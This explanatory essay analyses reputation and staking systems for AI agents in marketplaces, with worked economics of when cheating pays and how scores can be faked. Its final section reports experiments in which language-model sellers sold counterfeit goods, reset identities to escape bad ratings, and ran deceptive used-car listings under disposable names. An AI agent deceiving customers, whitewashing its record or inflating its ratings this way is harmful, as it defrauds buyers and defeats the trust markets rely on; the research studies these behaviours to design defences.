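Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the decision to cash in a reputation, with AI agents on blockchains as their main application. They describe an agent's record with two numbers between 0 and 1. *F* is the level of its reputation, roughly its average score. *M* is the record's maturity, the amount of recent evidence behind that score. After a period of honest work, the two numbers become

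F′ = (1 − λ)F + λs(q)

M′ = (1 − ρ)M + ρσ

where s(q) is the rating that work of quality *q* earns, σ is the amount of new activity, and λ and ρ set how fast the record changes.

A *demand function*, v(F, M), gives the amount of business that customers entrust to the agent. It rises with both the score F and the maturity M, and is zero if either is zero. In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues use the square root of F × M. An agent with a score of 0.81 then gets 0.18 units of business if its maturity is 0.04, and 0.81 units if its maturity is 0.81.

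In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes what it can and starts again with a poor record. The table gives the values from one of Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples, scaled up to an agent that handles $10,000 a month.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Business that customers entrust to the agent each month | $10,000 |
| f | Share of it that the agent earns as an honest fee | 6%, or $600 |
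| θ | Share that it can take by cheating | 70%, or $7,000 |
| κR | Cost of re-entering the market afterwards | $500 |
| v₀ | Monthly business under the new identity | $100 |
| β | Value today of a dollar earned next month | 90 cents |

The sum is simplest when each new rating barely changes the record. An honest agent then keeps the same business indefinitely, and a cheat stays at the bottom. The value today of honest work is

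fv + βfv + β²fv + … = fv / (1 − β) = $600 / 0.1 = $6,000.

A cheat gets $7,000 at once and pays $500 to come back. If it then behaves, it earns $6 a month from next month on, which is worth $54 today. Cheating therefore pays if

θv − κR + βfv₀ / (1 − β) > fv / (1 − β).

The left side is $7,000 − $500 + $54 = $6,554, so the agent does better by stealing. A less successful agent would stay honest at the same prices:

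| Monthly business | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $254 |
| $4,460 | $2,676 | $2,676 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 |

An agent that works its way up from $1,000 to $10,000 a month will therefore reach a level, about $4,460, at which its owner gains more by stealing than by staying honest. The agent's record is spotless and accurate until then, and it looks better as the agent approaches that level.

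A better reputation gives an agent more to lose by cheating, but it also lets the agent steal more. In this example, each extra dollar of monthly business adds 60 cents to the value of honest work and 70 cents to the haul from cheating, so cheating becomes more tempting as reputation grows. In general, this happens when θ is greater than f / (1 − β). A higher fee or a more patient owner can reverse it. If the owner valued next month's dollar at 95 cents instead of 90, each extra dollar of business would add $1.20 to the value of honest work, and even the agent with $10,000 a month would stay honest.

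When the owner is patient and re-entry is almost free, the danger shifts from large agents to small ones. Suppose a dollar next month is still worth 95 cents today, but re-entry costs $10 instead of $500. A cheat that returns with $100 of monthly business can steal $70 and pay $10 to re-enter, gaining $60 a month, while honest work would bring it only $6. It therefore keeps cheating, and in the condition above, the honest income after its return is replaced by later thefts worth $1,140 today. Agents with less than about $2,260 of monthly business would then cheat repeatedly, while bigger ones would stay honest. Friedman and Resnick's newcomers suffer because of these repeat cheats. The $2,260 figure is probably too high, since the simplified calculation assumes that an honest newcomer's business never grows.

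At the original prices, a buyer who plans to steal can pay $554 more for the $10,000-a-month identity than a buyer who plans to run it honestly.

### What happens when records move faster

Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically on a grid of 300 levels of reputation and 300 of maturity. When each rating changed the record by only a thousandth, the boundary between honest and dishonest agents nearly matched the simple formula. When ratings changed the record faster, the boundary matched the formula less well, and in some places temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation. The formula therefore works fairly well for a long record that changes slowly, but poorly for a score that jumps after every few jobs.

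They also compared a cheat that has to start again under a new identity, as in the sums above, with one that keeps its old identity and has a bad rating added. Keeping the old identity generally made cheating worthwhile for more agents. If each new rating counts for a tenth of the score, an agent with a score of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.9 falls only to 0.81 after a theft, and its maturity survives. By their demand function, it loses about 5% of its business. This agent is better off keeping its identity than whitewashing, although whitewashing is usually treated as the cheat's escape. A market deters cheating more if it can tie a serious theft to an identity and make that identity unusable than if it averages the theft in with the good jobs.

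### What a stake adds

The $10,000-a-month agent's reputation was worth only $554 too little to keep it honest, and a deposit can make up the difference. Gatta and colleagues set the deposit as a share of the business the agent handles, and assume that an agent that cheats always forfeits it. An honest agent also loses what it could have earned by using the deposit elsewhere, which in the example is 3 cents a month for each dollar.

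A stake of $790, about 7.9% of monthly business, is enough to make cheating no more profitable than honesty. It reduces the value of cheating from $6,554 to about $5,762. It also costs the honest agent $24 a month, or 4% of its fee, and so reduces the value of honesty from $6,000 to about $5,763. The stake can be much smaller than the $7,000 at risk because an agent that cheats also stands to lose its future fees.

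If the owner cared only about this month's income, the stake would have to provide almost all the deterrence. It would need to be about $6,080, and would cost the honest agent $182 a month, almost a third of its fee. Comparing the two stakes fairly measures reputation's value as a deterrent. Reputation provides most of the deterrence for a patient owner, but none for an owner who has already decided to leave.

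Stakes can also affect the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that never cheat, a larger stake never increases effort and can reduce it. Extra business is worth less when it requires a larger deposit, so an agent has less reason to do excellent work to attract it. Other things equal, a higher score never increases effort either, because the agent has less to gain from raising it further. Having more evidence behind the score has the opposite effect, because customers respond more to it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it or accepting assets that have few other uses.

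Gatta and colleagues found one case where a larger stake increases the temptation to cheat. It can happen to agents with a lot of business when locking up a dollar costs more per month than 1 − β, which is 10 cents in the example. An honest agent pays that cost every month, while a cheat loses the stake once. Under the model's assumptions, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat, because the agents affected were already comfortably better off being honest. The researchers leave open what happens if the deposit costs more than the fee it lets the agent earn.

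Larger stakes can fail to deter theft if we drop the assumption that a cheat always loses its stake. Suppose the theft still ruins the agent's name, but the market proves fault and seizes the stake only one time in four. Each extra dollar of stake then lowers the value of cheating by about 25 cents and the value of honesty by 30 cents. No stake is large enough to make honesty the better choice, and a larger one makes cheating relatively more attractive. A market like this would have to get better at establishing fault before asking for larger deposits.

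*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a way to do so for promises that software can check. A provider might promise that its email assistant will write only to people on a given list. The provider deposits a reserve before anyone uses the assistant, and the system records what the assistant does. A customer who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a bond. A verifier then checks the record against the promise, and if it finds a breach, the customer is paid from whatever is left in the reserve. This works for a list of email addresses, but the pump firm would be complaining that a Portuguese sentence is misleading, which is much harder to write as a rule.

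Buyers can also reduce how much the agent can steal by withholding some payment until delivery. If the pump firm and other customers withheld enough to cut the stealable share from 70% to 64%, the agent would prefer honesty even without a stake. ERC-8183, another proposed Ethereum standard, supports this by holding a customer's money until an evaluator accepts the work. The evaluator then has to be honest and able to judge the work.

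All these figures depend on numbers that Gatta and colleagues chose to illustrate the model, which they have not fitted to data from any market. The real stealable share could be far from 70%. They also average out the luck of individual ratings and treat all customers alike. Most importantly, they assume the owner works out the value of every future month and acts on it. Some owners are honest even when it doesn't pay, and a seller run by a language model may not plan its exit at all.

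In the model, the money at risk also depends on the agent's reputation, but a buyer can give a small agent an unusually large order. Suppose a customer offers a single $10,000 order, paid in advance, to the agent that handles $1,000 a month and prefers to stay honest. Honest work would be worth $1,140 to the agent, counting the fee on the order and all later business, while cheating would be worth $6,554. The agent's ratings may all be accurate, but they come from jobs where it had little to gain by stealing, so the pump firm would benefit from checking how large those jobs were.

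## How slowly a score registers that an agent has changed

The pump firm could check the size of every past job and still hire badly if the agent had changed since doing those jobs. Suppose a translation agent has succeeded in all 500 of its jobs. Its owner then replaces its language model with a cheaper one, and half its jobs start to fail. Even if nobody lies about the change and every customer rates every job correctly and immediately, new customers will keep hiring the agent until its score falls far enough to deter them.

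Say they want a score of at least 90%. If the score is a lifetime average, its expected value after *n* more jobs is

(500 + 0.5n) / (500 + n).

If a translation agent does 500 jobs perfectly and then begins to get half of its jobs wrong, the share of all its jobs done correctly after n more jobs is (500 + 0.5n) / (500 + n). A score calculated this way stays at or above 90% for the first 125 jobs after the change. By then about 62 customers have received a bad translation. An agent that started with 5,000 perfect jobs would stay at or above 90% for 1,250 jobs, so the longer an agent's good record, the longer its decline stays hidden.

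A lifetime average over many jobs rises and falls slowly. The translation agent could fail its first 55 jobs after the switch before its average dropped below 90%. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) describes reputation as usually slow to build and quick to damage, which may be true of a person caught in a scandal but not of this kind of average.

The wait is longer when some customers don't leave ratings. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) found that eBay buyers are more likely to rate a seller's earlier transactions than its later ones, so new ratings become scarcer as old ones accumulate. If only one customer in four rated the translation agent, those 125 ratings would take 500 jobs to collect.

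### Forgetting old jobs

A lifetime average makes sense if an agent's chance of success never changes, because then a job from two years ago is as informative as yesterday's. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that many trust scores rest on this static assumption. One of them is the basic version of a score that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online commerce. If *r* is the amount of good feedback and *s* the amount of bad, the score is

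(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The added 1 and 2 start a newcomer at 50% and matter less as feedback accumulates.

Jøsang and Ismail then add a *forgetting factor*, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new rating, the system multiplies both *r* and *s* by λ. With λ = 0.98, the latest job counts fully, the one before it counts 98%, and a job fifty places back counts 36%. The weights of a long record add up to about 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50, so the score is based on the equivalent of about 50 fully counted jobs.

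Leaving out the added 1 and 2, each new score is 98% of the old score plus 2% of the latest result. The translation agent's expected score after *n* jobs with the cheaper model is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ.

The score drops below 90% at the twelfth job after the change, when 0.98ⁿ first falls below 0.8. By then about six customers have received bad work, compared with 62 under the lifetime average. With the 1 and 2 put back into the formula, the score drops below 90% at the tenth job.

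In another of Jøsang and Ismail's examples, an agent receives 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. If old ratings keep their full weight, its score ends at 50%. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, their formula gives a score below 50% after seven bad ratings and 14% by the end.

Forgetting also limits how high a score can get. With a factor of 0.98, *r* can never exceed 50, so even an agent that never fails can't score above 51/52, or 98.1%. With a factor of 0.9, the maximum is 91.7%, so no agent could meet a buyer's requirement of 95%.

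Jøsang and Ismail would set the factor by the "expected rapidity of change", which somebody has to estimate. Dai, Jin and colleagues (2018) made this kind of estimate for restaurants on Yelp in *Optimal Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*. Their adjusted average accounts for changes in quality over time and for reviewers who are strict, careless or influenced by earlier reviews. It is considerably more informative than the plain average. But restaurants may be a poor guide to agents, since a kitchen's decline tends to take months, while an agent's owner can change the model between two jobs.

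### What a shorter memory costs

A score that responds quickly to a real decline in an agent's performance also fluctuates more by chance. Suppose an honest agent always has a 90% chance of succeeding at a job. The variance of a single result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The variance of the score is this figure times the sum of the squared weights, which for a factor of 0.98 is 0.02 / 1.98, or about 0.0101. The square root of the product is 0.030, so the score has a standard deviation of 3 points. A lifetime average over 500 jobs would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

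A buyer with a cut-off of 90% would turn this honest agent away about half the time under either rule, since the agent's true rate is also 90%. Lowering the cut-off to 85% mostly prevents these rejections under the lifetime average, but with the forgetting factor the agent's score would still fall below the cut-off about one time in twenty.

Forgetting also makes fake praise more effective. Suppose the agent has had a long bad spell and its score is 50%. Its owner opens some new wallets and adds *k* fake successes. With a factor of 0.98, the score becomes

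1 − 0.5 × 0.98ᵏ,

which passes 90% when 0.98ᵏ falls below 0.2. That takes 80 fakes. If the score is instead a lifetime average over 500 jobs, half of them failures, the owner needs

(250 + k) / (500 + k) > 0.9,

or more than 2,000 fakes. Each fake success adds to the praise, but under forgetting it also shrinks the weight of every genuine complaint.

The same sums for other memories, assuming a long record in each case with a forgetting factor, give the following:

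| Scoring rule | Jobs at 50% before a perfect score falls below 90% | Fakes needed to lift a score from 50% to above 90% | Standard deviation for an honest agent at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.9 | 3 | 16 | 6.9 points |
| Factor 0.98 | 12 | 80 | 3.0 points |
| Factor 0.995 | 45 | 322 | 1.5 points |
| Plain average of the last 99 jobs | 20 | 80 | 3.0 points |
| Lifetime average, 500 jobs | 126 | 2,001 | 1.3 points |

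For the forgetting factors, both the time to a warning and the number of fakes needed grow roughly in proportion to the length of the memory. A market that halves the time it takes to notice a decline therefore also roughly halves the number of fakes needed to simulate a recovery. I don't think this is a case for the lifetime average, which protects against fakes by responding slowly to everything, but it does mean that keeping records current makes them easier to fake.

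Forgetting old results reduces the number of fake successes an agent needs to repair its score, but not the number it needs to maintain it. An agent that still fails half its jobs needs about four fakes for every real job to hold its score at 90%, whichever rule the market uses. With forgetting, the agent can use fewer fakes to repair its record just before a valuable order, then let it decay again.

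A score can also count only ratings from a fixed period, and tests on payment data have used windows of 15 to 90 days. Fake ratings don't push old complaints out of such a window, but the agent's owner can wait for the complaints to expire. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from more valuable transactions. Eighty fake one-cent jobs would then barely count. However, owners who pay themselves get the money back, so large fake jobs may cost little more than small ones. A market could also make complaints lose weight more slowly than praise, but then a rival's fake complaints would last longer too.

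### How much history buyers should see

The length of the record also affects how the agent behaves. *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, by Aperjis and Johari, studies markets where buyers see a seller's average rating over a fixed number of past transactions. Aperjis and Johari look for the number that makes honesty the seller's best choice under the widest range of conditions.

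The best window length isn't obvious, because it depends on how patient a seller's owner is, and the market usually can't see that. Suppose a seller's income is proportional to its score. With a window of 10 sales, one bad rating lowers the score by 10 points for 10 sales, and with a window of 100 it lowers the score by 1 point for 100 sales. Both losses add up to 100. But if the owner values each sale at 5% less than the one before, the losses are worth about 76 today with the short window and only 19 with the long one. If the owner discounts each sale by only 0.1%, they are worth about 99 and 95. A long window therefore gives a less noisy score and deters patient owners almost as well as a short one, but it hardly deters impatient owners.

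*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) models buyers who see how many of a seller's last *K* jobs were done well, but not in what order. Some sellers always do good work, and the rest do whatever pays best. Pei proves that a patient seller can get nearly the full value of a good reputation by always doing good work, even if *K* is 1. Short records therefore don't remove the reward for good work, at least where such work costs the seller less when buyers trust the seller, as the model assumes.

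Buyers, however, can be sure of nearly the best possible outcome only if *K*, the number of recent jobs they can see, is below some cut-off. Suppose they will hire any seller whose risk of bad work is under 20%, and *K* is 10. A seller that shirks on every tenth job always shows one bad job. Buyers can tell that it isn't one of the sellers that always work well, but they put the risk for their own job at about 10% and hire it anyway. The seller can keep this up indefinitely. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (Aldini, 2016) lists alternating between good and bad behaviour as an *on-off* attack, and this is a mild form of it. If *K* is 3, buyers who see one bad job put the risk at about a third and don't hire the seller, so it does better to keep its record clean.

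In Pei's main model, buyers see the seller's actual choices, but ratings also reflect luck. An honest agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 27% chance of at least one failure in its last three jobs. A buyer who stopped hiring a translator after one failure would lose many good ones.

### Why a settled reputation wears away

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, modeled a market where buyers see the whole history but can observe the seller's effort only through noisy results. The pump firm is in a similar position, since a poor translation may go unnoticed and a careful one may draw a complaint. In the model, the seller is either committed to careful work or an opportunist who can imitate it. Cripps and colleagues proved that the opportunist can't keep up the imitation forever unless it would choose careful work even without a reputation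 to protect.

The more settled a belief is, the less a new result changes it. Suppose careful jobs succeed 90% of the time and careless ones 50%. A buyer who thinks the seller is equally likely to be careful or careless lowers the chance of "careful" from 50% to 17% after one failure. A buyer who is already 99.9% sure the seller is careful lowers it only to 99.5%. A small lapse then barely hurts the seller, so it allows itself another. Cripps and colleagues explain that these lapses add up until buyers almost surely learn what the seller is. The argument depends on results being a noisy sign of effort. If buyers could see effort directly, a single lapse would reveal the seller as an opportunist, and the fear of that could keep it careful permanently.

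The result concerns the distant future, so a patient seller may still profit from its reputation for a long time before then. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some source of new doubt about what kind of seller it is. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, supply one by letting chance occasionally replace the seller without the buyers seeing it. They prove that the long-run seller then has a guaranteed minimum return at every point in its history, not only at the start. Hidden replacement makes any particular record less reliable, but buyers who know that the translation agent might have a new owner or model keep checking its latest jobs, which gives the owner a reason to keep the work good.

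Limiting the record can have a similar effect. Liu and Skrzypacz (2009), in *Limited Records and Reputation*, also find that when buyers see only a limited history, there is a minimum return that holds at any moment. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, considers a platform that sees every past signal and shows buyers only a rating based on them. The latest job always has a weight of 2% in a score with a forgetting factor of 0.98, however long the agent has been working, but only 0.02% in a lifetime average of 5,000 jobs.

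These results assume that sellers and buyers reason correctly about each other. An agent whose quality fell because its owner bought a cheaper model may not be responding to incentives at all, but the scoring arithmetic still applies to it.

### Cheating before the ratings arrive

In the example so far, every rating appeared as soon as the job ended. Real customers may take days to find a mistake and longer to report it. Suppose the translation agent does 100 jobs before the first rating of its new model appears. The forgetful score then falls below 90% after 112 jobs instead of 12, and the lifetime average after 226 instead of 126. The forgetful score still gives the warning 114 jobs sooner, but this now cuts the wait by about half instead of nine-tenths.

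In *The Reputation Lag Attack*, Sirur and Muller formally model a seller that exploits this delay. Users pass news about the attacker to one another at random times. Whenever the attacker gets a chance to act, it can treat a user well, cheat a user, or wait. Each user accepts or refuses a deal based on the news that has reached it. The attack succeeds when a user accepts a deal it would have refused had it known everything the other users knew.

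If the score ignores the dates of past actions, the attacker's best order is to behave well first, then wait, then cheat as much as it can. Sirur and Muller prove this by swapping neighbouring actions. Moving a good deed earlier gives news of it more time to spread, and moving a cheat later gives news of it less, so each swap leaves the attacker looking at least as good to every user. Jøsang and Ismail describe a similar real case, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805 after two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

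Sirur and Muller also prove that faster communication among users never helps the attacker. They suggest scores that fade with time as a simple defence, because a sudden change in behaviour would show up more strongly. This helps once some bad reports have arrived, but it can't protect customers who hire the agent before then.

Their last theorem is that working out whether an attacker can fit in a given number of cheats is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives only limited protection, because a thief doesn't need the best possible plan. An agent that can accept 200 prepaid orders in the same minute only has to do so before the first customer complains. Sirur and Muller found no well-documented attacks of this kind and don't know how common they are, though they note that investigators may have recorded some under other names, such as fake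 ratings.

### Sudden changes and idle agents

A forgetting factor suits an agent that changes gradually. When the owner swaps the model, the old ratings immediately become much less relevant, but they still carry 98% of the weight after the first new job and 78% after the twelfth. Faster forgetting would reduce their influence sooner, but it would also make the score noisier while the agent stays the same. No way of weighting the ratings can show how good the new model is until it has done some jobs.

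An agent that nobody has hired lately has the same problem. If ratings lose weight only with each new job, six idle months leave its score unchanged. If they lose weight over time instead, a plain weighted average still doesn't change, because every weight shrinks in the same proportion. A high score does fall under a system like Jøsang and Ismail's, which starts newcomers at 50%. Suppose an agent finishes its last job with good feedback worth 500 fresh ratings and no bad feedback, and the weight of each rating halves every 30 days. After 180 days, the feedback is worth 7.8 ratings, and the score has fallen from 99.8% to 89.8%. The agent may be as good as ever, but its score has fallen because there is little recent evidence about it, so a buyer should see the amount of recent evidence as well as the score.

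If the owner announces the change, the market can reset the record instead of waiting for it to fade. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, the translation agent would go back to 50% and need nine straight successes to pass 90% again. Customers are then warned before the first bad job instead of after the twelfth. Between announcements, the market can keep a long memory, which makes scores steadier and harder to fake.

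But a full reset penalizes owners for being candid. An owner who announces the cheaper model loses a nearly perfect score immediately, while one who keeps quiet can expect to stay at or above 90% for about another 125 jobs under the lifetime average. A full reset also lets owners whitewash a bad agent's record without changing its name. After 500 jobs with 250 failures, an owner could announce an "update", restart at 50%, and pass 90% with nine fake successes instead of more than 2,000.

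The market could keep part of the old record, for example by reducing all earlier ratings to a tenth of their weight. The agent with 500 successes would then fall below 90% after 13 bad-model jobs, almost as quickly as with the forgetting factor. The agent with 250 failures would need 201 fakes, more than the 80 it needs under forgetting but far fewer than the 2,001 it needs when old ratings keep their full weight. Reducing the weight of only the positive ratings would close that loophole, but an owner who had really repaired the agent would then need more than 2,200 successes to recover.

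How much to discount old ratings depends on how much the change affects the agent's work. An agent shouldn't lose 500 ratings over a corrected spelling in its instructions, but a new model might justify dropping nearly all of them. Someone other than the owner also has to be able to detect the change, for example through credentials that are valid for only one version of the agent.

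## Experiments in simulated markets of language-model agents

Economic models of reputation assume that sellers choose the most profitable strategy. Researchers have recently had language models play the sellers and buyers to see how they behave. Each agent gets a *prompt*, a written description of its role, goal and available actions, and then trades for several rounds. The researchers know which goods are fake, so they can count every lie, which nobody can do in a real market. But the agents have only the information in the prompt, and small differences in its wording can change their behavior.

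### Where reputation keeps agents cooperating

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results, from tests of a reputation system called RepuNet on groups of 20 agents. One of the three games tested was the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Friedman and Resnick's market. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two cheats get 1 each, and when a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompts described half of the agents as self-interested and half as altruistic.

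After each meeting, an agent using RepuNet wrote a short assessment of its partner and gave it a score between −1 and 1. It could pass its opinion on to a third agent, and it decided whether to stay in contact with the partner. In the other two games, agents chose whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme that helped everyone, or entrusted money to a partner who could keep more than the agreed share. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and ran each game five times. These are the average rates of cooperation over the last five rounds:

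| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Two other models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Both cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet, and 10% and 25% without it.

Reputation clearly helped in RepuNet, but gossip added only two to four percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from agents assessing partners they had met themselves, and such meetings are easy in a group of 20 that plays many rounds. The garden-pump firm has only others' opinions of the two translation agents, so it would be relying on gossip, the part of RepuNet that helped least.

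None of the three games included agents set up to lie. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, and no agent could earn anything by praising a bad partner. Listeners judged how credible gossip was, partly from the gossiper's own reputation. That might stop a single liar with a poor reputation, but it would help a group of colluding liars who had already praised each other.

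In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that RepuNet starts with altruists in the group. In their own system, ALIGN, every agent is self-interested. One of their tests is a donation game in which no two agents meet more than once, so nobody can repay a favour directly. In each round, a donor can give up an amount *c* to give its partner a larger benefit *b*. The partner then broadcasts a message about what the donor did, and in the next round each takes the opposite role with a new partner.

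Suppose donors help only agents that nobody has reported for refusing to help. A donor who pays *c* today can then expect to receive *b* in the next round, while one who refuses gets nothing. If γ is the value today of a dollar received next round, helping pays when

γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c / b.

If help costs the giver $2 and is worth $5 to the recipient, helping is profitable only if there are public messages and a dollar in the next round is worth at least 40 cents today. Helping is also unprofitable if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody helps in that round, so there is no reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first.

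The calculation assumes that recipients report truthfully. Zhu and colleagues point out that cooperation collapses if all recipients send false messages, however patient the agents are. Recipients in their game have little reason to lie, since sending a message is free and nobody pays for a favourable one. Reviewers in a real market may be the seller's partners or competitors, which would give them a reason to lie.

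Zhu and colleagues tested eight models and found that gossip consistently increased cooperation. Without gossip, some models never helped, as theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini still helped 36% of the time. Models built for step-by-step reasoning cooperated only when a good reputation made it worthwhile, whereas chat models often cooperated even when it wasn't. This suggests that results from older chat models may overstate how cooperative their successors will be.

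Zhu and colleagues also report that ALIGN withstands colluding gossipers because agents compare what they hear with their own experience. A first-time buyer can't make this comparison because it has no experience to draw on.

### Sellers who can fake quality

TruthMarketTwin is a simulated shop in which sellers can lie about quality. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, filled it with ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, and ran each version of the market five times for ten rounds. Prices are fixed and depend on what the seller advertises:

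| What the seller does | Cost | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

After each purchase, the buyer learns the true quality and gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about five weaknesses of such a system, taken from Kerr and Cohen's *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009), a work on how strategic agents defeat trust and reputation systems. The last column gives the share of answers in favour of exploiting each weakness.

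| Weakness | How a seller exploits it | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheats in the final round, with no later sales to lose | 100% |
| Re-entry | Drops a bad record and starts again with a clean one (whitewashing) | 63.4% |
| Early window | Cheats at the start, before buyers have any history to read | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Earns a good name on small sales, then cheats on large ones | 23.2% |
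| Rating lag | Cheats before the bad ratings become visible | 16.2% |

These figures are shares of answers, not of sellers, because Lei and colleagues asked every seller every question in every round, which gave 100 answers per question in each run. The unanimous answer on exit matches what theory predicts for a seller with no future, but most of the questions were hypothetical, and their wording probably affected the results. In the re-entry question, the researchers told every seller that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud, even if it had none. For value imbalance, they asked whether the seller would cut its prices to build a reputation quickly. An honest newcomer might well do that, and no seller in this market could, because prices were fixed. To exploit the rating lag, a seller had to choose an answer that began "I plan to act dishonestly". The corresponding answer about the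 early window mentioned only selling low quality, which may be why sellers chose it more than twice as often.

The sellers' actions are better evidence. In the same runs, they listed 131.6 fakes on average, about 26% of all goods, and reset their identities 10.6 times, about once per seller. So they cheated and whitewashed without instructions to do so.

The sellers cheated much less than they could have, though. The buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Each round, a seller could afford either nine fakes, for a profit of $54, or four genuine high-quality goods, for a profit of $16. Lei and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing seller would sell only fakes in every round. GPT-4o didn't, perhaps because it was told in its prompt that a better rating might attract more buyers. The experiment therefore shows how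 sellers behave when they are told that ratings might matter, but not whether ratings deter cheating when buyers act on them. A reasoning model might sell far more fakes if it noticed that buyers bought everything.

### Staked warrants

Lei and colleagues then added *warrants*, which are stakes attached to a single claim. A seller who advertises high quality can deposit $8 behind the claim. A buyer who receives low quality can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and wins the deposit. A fake normally earns the seller $6, but a fake with a warrant loses the seller $2 if the buyer challenges it. If buyers challenge these fakes with probability *p*, a fake earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when *p* is above 1/4.

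With warrants available, sales of fakes fell from 45.8 per run to 14.0, and sales of genuine high-quality goods rose from 216 to 365. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Lei and colleagues note that Mehta and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with language-model sellers and human buyers, which makes the direction of the result more believable.

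However, the deposits may not have worked as the theory describes. Fourteen fakes at $6 each come to $84, exactly the dishonest profit that Lei and colleagues report, so either no seller lost a deposit over a fake or the totals leave out the penalties. Warrants were also optional. Since buyers bought everything, a seller could leave the warrant off a fake and keep the full $6, and Lei and colleagues point out that a calculating seller would do that. The GPT-4o sellers mostly became more honest anyway. They seem to have responded to the description of a penalty they could easily have avoided, and a more capable model might not.

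The starting figure of 45.8, from a market with ratings and no warrants, is also unstable. The same kind of market produced 131.6 fakes in the runs with the five questions, and the gap between the two figures is larger than the whole effect of the warrants.

In another set of runs, Lei and colleagues posted bad financial news in a channel where sellers could message each other. The table gives the average number of fakes sold per run.

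| News | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no messages between sellers | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Rivals cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants nearly eliminated fakes after the news about fees or loans, but they made almost no difference after news of a price war. The drop from 9.8 to 8.0 is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 7. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war squeezes profit margins and so weakens the case for honesty. But the sellers had only read that their rivals were cutting prices. Prices and costs stayed fixed throughout, so margins did not change.

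Surprisingly, sellers under pressure sold far fewer fakes than sellers under no pressure. Pressure probably didn't make them honest. The sellers under pressure could also talk to each other, and five runs of each kind are too few to separate the causes.

### One principal behind many sellers

Buyers face a different problem when several sellers are secretly the same party. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A single principal ran 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. Its cars were all in poor condition and worth about $5,000 each, but it advertised them as better and varied the writing style so that its listings didn't look alike.

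In each round, a buyer saw up to five listings, each with a price, a description and the seller's rating, and could buy at most one car. After buying, it voted on whether the description had been accurate. A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten, and every new identity started at 80%. When one of the principal's identities fell below 30%, the principal replaced it with a new one. Only buyers who had bought a car could vote, so the experiment tests disposable identities, not fake reviews.

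Karten and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the sellers and models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for the buyers. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the ratings of the principal's identities fell to between 40% and 50%. The principal took less than 5% of all revenue with three deceptive sellers, and 10% to 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model.

When nine of the twelve sellers were deceptive, buyers still avoided most of the bad cars. But they used the ratings inconsistently, and some kept buying from sellers with poor ratings. Honest trade also suffered because buyers turned down more of the cars they saw. They bid on about ten cars a round when three sellers were deceptive, but only six when nine were.

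A buyer that refused everyone rated below 60% would have avoided the identities whose ratings had fallen, but not the new ones, which start at 80%. Raising the cut-off to 90% would exclude those too, but honest newcomers also start at 80% and would never make a first sale. This is the problem of free names that Friedman and Resnick described. Agent Bazaar charges newcomers no dues. It also makes cheating easier because, once an identity has ten votes, its principal doesn't need to replace it until eight of the last ten are negative.

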